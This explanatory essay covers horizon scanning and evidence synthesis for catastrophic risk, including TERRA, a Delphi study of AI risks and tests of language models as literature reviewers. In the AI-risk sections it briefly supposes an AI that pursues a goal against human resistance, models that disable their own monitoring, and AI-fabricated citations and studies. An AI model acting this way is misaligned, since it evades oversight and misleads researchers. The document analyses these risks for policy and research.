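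CSER used the 2018 scheme when it gave evidence to a House of Lords committee on risk planning. In *Written evidence (RSK0063)*, Avin, Sundaram and colleagues cite the paper, recommend dividing the analysis of extreme risks into the same three components, and work through a disease outbreak as an example. They also recommend investing in systems where several risks intersect, including power and food. They cite Liu and colleagues on vulnerability, so CSER evidently treats the two classifications as compatible. The submission is evidence that CSER found the scheme useful for explaining risk to politicians, but because Avin led both it and the paper, it doesn't show that anyone else had adopted the scheme.

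### A living bibliography

Avin and colleagues wanted experts to write short summaries of the evidence in their fields for a central repository, with editors to keep the language consistent. One of their models was the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*. The closest anyone has come to this is The Existential Risk Research Assessment (TERRA), an online bibliography. *Accumulating evidence using crowdsourcing and machine learning* (2020), by Shackelford, Kemp and colleagues, describes TERRA. Sutherland is the paper's last author.

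The TERRA researchers searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, for terms such as "human extinction" and "global catastrophe". Volunteers read the titles and abstracts in random order and labelled each publication relevant or irrelevant. A relevant publication had to deal explicitly with the possibility, probability, impact or management of a global catastrophe, which they defined as one that causes at least about 10 million deaths. Anyone could take part, and the researchers invited those who assessed at least 500 publications to be co-authors.

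By the end of August 2018, 51 people had assessed 10,001 of the 12,635 publications. At least two people had assessed 5,961 of them, and Shackelford and colleagues report 87% agreement on these. That figure makes agreement look stronger than it was, because 4,239 of the 5,961 had been rejected by everyone who assessed them, and most of those were presumably easy to rule out. At least one person called the other 1,722 relevant, but a second person agreed on only 628 of them, little more than a third.

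The researchers then trained a neural network on 80% of the labelled publications that had abstracts and tested it on the other 20%. The network turned the first 200 words of each abstract into numbers that represent how the words relate to one another, and used these to estimate the probability that the publication was relevant. The researchers could adjust the threshold for counting a publication as relevant to trade recall (the share of relevant publications that the network finds) against precision (the share of its selections that are relevant). They applied three thresholds to 2,758 publications that nobody had yet assessed.

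| Setting | Recall | Precision | Publications selected | Estimated number relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High recall | 96% | 24% | 1,258 | 305 |
| Medium recall | 75% | 33% | 696 | 233 |
| Low recall | 50% | 50% | 243 | 122 |

With the high-recall setting, a reader could skip more than half of the publications and miss only about 4% of the relevant ones. Three out of four selected publications would still be irrelevant, but this is better than reading at random, because Shackelford and colleagues estimate that only about 11% of all the publications were relevant. The 96% recall measures how well the network reproduced the volunteers' labels. Since the volunteers disagreed with each other, another group might have labelled many of the publications differently.

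A person checks every publication before it enters the main bibliography. Even so, according to CSER's *Key concepts* page about the project, volunteers were sometimes too permissive, and staff have had to remove some irrelevant publications by hand.

It is unclear whether the bibliography is still growing. According to the note to *Accumulating Evidence Using Crowdsourcing and Machine Learning* (2024), a reprint of the paper, CSER continues to maintain and update the bibliography. CSER also advertises monthly updates up to "today" on the project's home page, *The Existential Risk Research Assessment (TERRA)*. But the dated list in CSER's *TERRA updates 2019-2021* ends in January 2021, after 17 updates covering 128 publications. The dates of the newest entries in a downloaded copy would help show how current it is.

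TERRA also differs from the repository that Avin and colleagues had in mind because it groups catastrophes by cause. Under CSER's inclusion criteria, nuclear winter belongs with war or terrorism, asteroids with cosmic disasters and super-volcanoes with geological ones. Someone looking for evidence on feeding people without sunlight would have to search all three categories, although the 2018 paper's main example grouped these risks together. Adding a tag for the critical system affected would largely solve the problem.

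### What carries over from Conservation Evidence

Shackelford and colleagues hope that TERRA will grow into a "Doomsday Database" of the probability and impact of every class of risk, though they admit it is difficult to see how to achieve this. They point to Conservation Evidence as an example of what is possible. Sutherland founded that project to collect the evidence on every conservation action, such as putting up nest boxes or leaving strips of a field unploughed.

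Conservation Evidence uses subject-wide evidence synthesis. Evidence synthesis means finding, sorting and summarising all the studies on a question by a stated method. Normally a team does this for one question, and a team with another question has to start again. In the subject-wide version, researchers search the literature of a whole field once, write a short summary of each study that tested an action, and file it under that action. Panels of experts then judge how effective each action seems to be and how certain the evidence is. The researchers add new studies as they appear.

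Much of this would work for catastrophic risk, since reusable broad searches and standard summaries save effort in any field. The harder part would be finding evidence to summarise. A conservationist can put nest boxes in some woods and not in others, then count the birds, but nobody can run a trial of nuclear winters, and there are few past catastrophes to study instead. Sundaram and Mani note that even at the highest estimate, of 100 million deaths, the 1918 influenza pandemic killed about 5.4% of the world's population, which is below the 10% that many researchers require for a global catastrophe. It easily meets TERRA's threshold of 10 million deaths, so the number of past cases depends heavily on the definition.

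Researchers can, however, test parts of a catastrophe, and the 2018 scheme is useful for this. They can study how volcanic dust spreads, how often laboratories have accidents, and how much food a factory can make without sunlight. None of these studies shows that a precaution would prevent a global famine, but each can test one step in the argument. People building a database for catastrophic risk would do better to collect evidence on such steps than to wait for studies of whole catastrophes.

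TERRA excludes papers that are not explicitly about the risk to humanity, such as a paper on the geological evidence of a past asteroid impact, even though estimates of that risk depend on such evidence. TERRA is therefore mostly a guide to what people have written about catastrophes. The evidence on the separate steps remains scattered across geology, medicine and agriculture.

### Reading evidence about rare events

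"Twenty tips for interpreting scientific claims", a 2013 *Nature* article by Sutherland, Mark Burgman and the statistician David Spiegelhalter, gives policy makers a list of common errors. Such errors can also weaken a case assembled from separate steps, and several of the tips matter especially for rare and extreme events.

Dependencies between regions change the risks. Suppose two farming regions each have a 1 in 100 chance of losing their harvest in a given year. If the causes are unrelated, both fail together once in 10,000 years on average, but if the only cause is a dust cloud that covers both, they fail together once in 100 years. A global spread mechanism creates this kind of dependence, so multiplying the risks for separate regions can make a worldwide famine look far less likely than it is.

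Another tip warns against extrapolating beyond the data. A country that got through one bad harvest by importing grain might not survive five in a row when every exporter has lost its crop too. A related mistake is to treat the absence of an observed effect as proof that there is none. Eighty years without a nuclear war are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with an annual risk as high as about 3.7%.

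The base-rate fallacy, also on the list, affects how people interpret alarms from warning systems. A system might never miss a nuclear attack and give a false alarm on only one day in 1,000. If the chance of an attack on any day is 1 in 100,000, about 99% of its alarms will still be false. An officer who knew only that the system was right on 99.9% of days could easily conclude that almost all its alarms were real.

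## Using the methods on AI risk

Sutherland has written about AI mostly as a tool for conservation. He does not seem to have published a position on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) or on whether AI could cause a global catastrophe. His profile on the University of Cambridge's AI website covers horizon scanning and evidence-based conservation, but not AI risk. The 2018 classification includes weaponised AI among its eight scenarios, but Avin led that paper, with Sutherland as a co-author.

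*A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2016* (Sutherland, Broad and colleagues, 2016) included artificial superintelligence among its fifteen issues. WILDLABS (2016), an online community for conservation technology, classed it as one of the list's nine threats. In the 2026 scan, Sutherland and colleagues reported that the issue had developed rapidly, citing as evidence that AI now identifies species, processes images and recordings, and makes maps. They worry that money will go to large organisations that can work remotely, and that conservation will lose local knowledge and field skills. But narrow AI tools could do these tasks and have these effects, so they are a weak test of what the 2016 panel said about superintelligence.

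Three of the fifteen issues in the 2026 scan, which seems to be the latest, concern AI. Tiny machine learning puts small AI models on cheap sensors that need no internet connection, which could help to detect poachers in remote places. But the sensors may lack room to store their raw data, in which case nobody could check their results later. Optical chips, which compute with light, could reduce the energy used per calculation, but total energy use may still rise if people use AI more. Digital twins, which are simulations that draw on live data from a real system, might lead managers to neglect fieldwork.

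### A scan of AI for conservation

Sutherland is also the last author of *The potential for AI to revolutionize conservation*, a horizon scan published in December 2024. Reynolds, Beery and colleagues assembled 18 conservation scientists and nine computer scientists and AI specialists, who submitted 104 ideas. Each person scored the ideas alone, and the organisers took 28 forward to a workshop. The 25 people who attended spent ten minutes on each idea before scoring it again. The final list of 21 includes recognising individual animals by their calls, monitoring the online wildlife trade and using AI to review the scientific literature.

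The procedure is similar to that of the yearly scans, but the criteria differ. Participants judged each idea on a combination of its potential impact and its likelihood of being realised, and did not consider novelty, so the result is closer to a selection of promising uses than to a search for surprises.

Because of time zones, some people scored only part of the short list. The organisers stretched these partial rankings to cover the full scale. That works if the ideas someone missed were about as good as the ones they scored, which is doubtful because each session had its own subject.

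The 21 ideas are all beneficial uses, and Reynolds and colleagues discuss the harms separately. Funders might move money from fieldwork to wealthy institutions. Data might flow from poorer countries to richer ones while instructions about land use flow back, a pattern they call "AI colonialism". Poachers could use tracking tools to find rare animals, and companies could falsify satellite data to exaggerate their restoration work and earn more credits. These are serious problems for conservation, but far less severe than a global catastrophe.

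### Asking experts about AI risk

Scans of AI risk that follow Sutherland's procedure are hard to find. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, report a large Delphi study from late 2025 that resembles his scans in some ways.

| | AI for conservation | AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 27 | 272 |
| Starting list | 104 ideas from participants | 24 risks fixed in advance |
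| Who scored what | everyone scored the whole long list | experts rated severity only for risks in their own field |
| Exchange of views | workshop discussion | written reasons, shared between rounds |
| Result | 21 selected ideas | estimates for the 24 risks |

The fixed list is the biggest difference, since nobody could propose a twenty-fifth risk. The list came from an earlier review that sorted 1,725 documented risks into 24 groups. One of these, harm to the welfare of AI systems, shows how hard it is to use a fixed scale for an unusual issue. The scale had no category for harm to an AI system, the experts interpreted the questions differently, and Saeri and colleagues left the results for this risk out of their main figures.

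The experts estimated how likely each risk was to have a catastrophic outcome by late 2030. They did this first on the assumption that governments and companies carry on as usual, and then on the assumption that they take practical, cost-effective precautions. These were the five risks with the highest expected severity:

| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Catastrophe, business as usual | Catastrophe, with precautions |
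|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |

The severity scores are too close to support any ranking of the five. Since different experts rated different risks, a small gap may also reflect who did the rating.

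The probabilities look alarming partly because "catastrophic" covers a wide range of outcomes. An outcome qualified if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. Treating the first two thresholds as equivalent values a life at $100,000, whereas US government agencies usually use a figure above $10 million. An expert who expected a very expensive cyberattack could give the same answer as one who expected mass death. Saeri and colleagues recognise that the thresholds may not be equivalent and that some experts may have focused on financial losses because they are easier to estimate.

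Even a million deaths would be about one person in 8,000, far below what most researchers mean by a global catastrophe. Forecasters in tournaments that set the threshold at about 800 million deaths gave probabilities of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. The study is stronger evidence that experts expect serious harm from many sources than that they expect a global catastrophe within five years.

The experts disagreed about what to worry about most. When they picked their top three concerns from the whole list, 26.8% included weapons and cyberattacks, the most popular choice. If everyone had picked at random, each risk would have received 12.5%.

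### AI in the 2018 classification

The 2018 scheme, with its three dimensions of critical systems, spread and failures of prevention, helps to sort out a list like this one. Competitive dynamics, meaning a race in which developers or states release unsafe systems, does not kill people directly. In the scheme, it is a prevention failure beyond the level of any one institution. A cyberattack that cuts off electricity damages a critical system, and the race may be one cause of the attack. Adding up the probabilities for all 24 risks would therefore count the same disaster several times. Saeri and colleagues also warn against combining them because the outcomes are probably correlated.

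The 2018 scenarios leave out AI accidents and the loss of human control of an AI system. An accident is fairly easy to add. For example, if power grids in many countries relied on the same AI model, one fault could black them all out. The shared software would be the spread mechanism, and the prevention failure might be that a regulator didn't require a backup.

Loss of control over an AI system is harder to classify. An analyst can trace the chain from an asteroid impact to famine because the dust blocks sunlight whatever anyone does to protect the food supply. An AI system that pursued a goal against human resistance could switch to another route when people blocked the first, as a human attacker can. The scenario would then occupy much of the grid, and protecting any single critical system would help less than it appeared to. Precautions that work whichever route the AI takes, such as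 not building it or keeping emergency food, would be more reliable.

As another test, suppose researchers used an AI model to find a mathematical weakness in some of the cryptographic algorithms that protect the internet. The 2018 paper includes no case like this, but one could classify it as follows.

| Dimension | Weak internet cryptography |
|---|---|
| Critical systems | sociotechnological: payments, health services and others that depend on secure connections |
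| Global spread mechanisms | human-made networks that use the same algorithms everywhere; replicators, if an attacker uses a computer worm |
| Prevention and mitigation failures | institutional: organisations put off replacing old algorithms; beyond institutional: each waits for its partners to switch first |

This placement helps to identify a precaution. If the weakness did not affect newer algorithms designed to resist quantum computers, adopting those algorithms would protect an organisation against both threats, much as emergency food would help in several kinds of catastrophe.

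The table doesn't measure how big the risk is. A flaw that would take years to exploit belongs in the same cells as one that would let criminals empty bank accounts tomorrow. To estimate the danger, an analyst would need to know which algorithms are weak, how many important systems still use them and what an attack costs.

### Familiar risks and fast changes

A horizon scan would probably leave out the gravest AI risks, because participants discard what they already know and most people on an AI panel have heard of loss of control. How much it leaves out depends on the audience. The 2026 conservation scan includes mirror life, meaning cells built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary organisms. Nobody has made such a cell, but Sutherland and colleagues note that one might evade immune systems and existing drugs, with severe consequences for people and ecosystems. Other scientists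 had already called urgently for precautions, but the issue could still be included because it was little known among conservationists.

Issue-centred scanning is better suited to a risk that the panel knows well. Participants would look for new signs of loss of control, such as models that disable their own monitoring, instead of voting on whether loss of control was a new issue.

Annual scans can also be too slow for AI, which can change a great deal in a year. Participants in the 2026 scan voted in September 2025, readers saw the results in December, and the next scan was a year away. If a panel decided in September that some AI ability was ten years away and a company demonstrated it in January, the panel would not meet again for eight months.

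Organisers could agree in advance which test results or incidents would trigger an extra round of scoring, much as some conservation bodies named the evidence that would make them act on an issue. An extra round need not be expensive, because participants can score from home.

### Language models as scanners and reviewers

AI might itself speed up the work. In a chapter first published in 2020, Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland wrote that computers might never outperform humans at understanding natural language. Five years later Sutherland co-authored a study in which language models, AI systems that learn from large amounts of text, matched experts on one fairly simple reading task.

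In *Careful design of Large Language Model pipelines enables expert-level retrieval*, Iyer, Christie and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on the Conservation Evidence database. One of the models wrote multiple-choice questions from the database, and two project staff selected 45 clear ones. Six of their colleagues, who had helped to build the database, answered 94.8% correctly on average. The two best models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, answered 97.8% correctly. The difference, between one and two questions out of 45, was not statistically significant. The experts typically took over two minutes per question, while the models answered almost instantly once a search had found the relevant pages.

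How the models searched mattered a good deal. On a larger set of 1,867 unchecked questions, GPT-4o did as follows.

| Documents given to GPT-4o | Search found the right document | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | not applicable | 69.8% |
| From a keyword search | 61.8% | 83.2% |
| From a search by meaning | 75.2% | 86.1% |
| From both searches, re-ranked | 83.2% | 90.2% |
| The right document | not applicable | 95.3% |

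The keyword result is relevant to catastrophic risk because TERRA, the bibliography of existential risk research, began with a keyword search. A search by meaning might find useful studies in geology or medicine that never mention human extinction.

The table's figures also imply that when a search missed the right document, GPT-4o still answered roughly two-thirds of the questions correctly, from memory, from related documents or by guessing. Someone who checked only the answers would therefore overestimate how well the search worked. Iyer and colleagues also chose questions with one clear answer in one document, so the test gives little evidence of how well models weigh conflicting studies. All ten models date from 2024, though, and current ones are much stronger.

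Participants in a horizon scan must also judge which developments matter, and a multiple-choice test with one right answer per question does not measure that ability. A model might favour its own submissions. Median ranks limit the influence of one biased participant, but if organisers filled a panel with copies of one model, a preference shared by the copies could decide the list.

Neither of the two AI-written submissions to the 2026 conservation scan made the final fifteen. This is almost no evidence that models are bad at proposing issues, since two issues picked at random from the 96 would both have missed the final fifteen about 71% of the time.

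For now it makes more sense for AI to collect candidates and for people to choose among them. *Research priorities for the long-term strategic research agenda for biodiversity* (Publications Office of the EU, 2026) describes an AI-assisted analysis of 87 sources that identified more than 8,000 research gaps, which a panel of experts reduced to 127 questions. Sutherland's 2005 exercise needed hundreds of people to produce about a thousand candidate questions. But the software worked from documents, while people can also report things that nobody has written down yet. A list of 8,000 is also too long for a panel to score properly, since even ten seconds per item would take each person 22 hours. The list has to be shortened first, and a model that rated importance badly could remove the best items before any expert saw them.

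AI can also contaminate the literature that reviewers depend on. Reynolds, Sutherland and others discussed this in a *Nature* comment in July 2025 (volume 643), and they fear a flood of convincing fake studies. The University of Cambridge's summary of the comment, *Will AI speed up literature reviews or derail them entirely*, describes a paper that was produced entirely by an AI system and passed peer review for a workshop at a leading machine learning conference. Reviewers already cite retracted papers without knowing it, and most of the affected reviews remain uncorrected a year after their authors have been told.

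The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines* reports an audit in which the rate of fabricated references was 57% higher in review articles than in other papers. Publishers had not responded in 98.4% of the affected cases. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*, fake references fit the topic, follow the correct format and carry the names of real researchers, which makes them hard to spot. A fake reference is less dangerous than a fake study, though, because anyone who looks for the cited paper will find that it does not exist.

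Sutherland and his co-authors propose a network of "living" evidence databases. AI would continually collect and sort new studies under human supervision, remove compromised ones and recalculate the results. Madhavapeddy (2025), in *Is AI poisoning the scientific literature*, adds that a network would be safer than a single repository, which its owner could erase. The New Republic's *How AI Is Reshaping Science's Most Trusted Tool* reports that leading evidence-synthesis organisations now support using AI in reviews, but a specialist it quotes complains that their guidance covers what to do but not how to do it.

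Retracted papers should be easy to remove because journals announce retractions. To catch convincing fakes that haven't been retracted, the network would still need people who know a field well enough to doubt a result and ask for the raw data.
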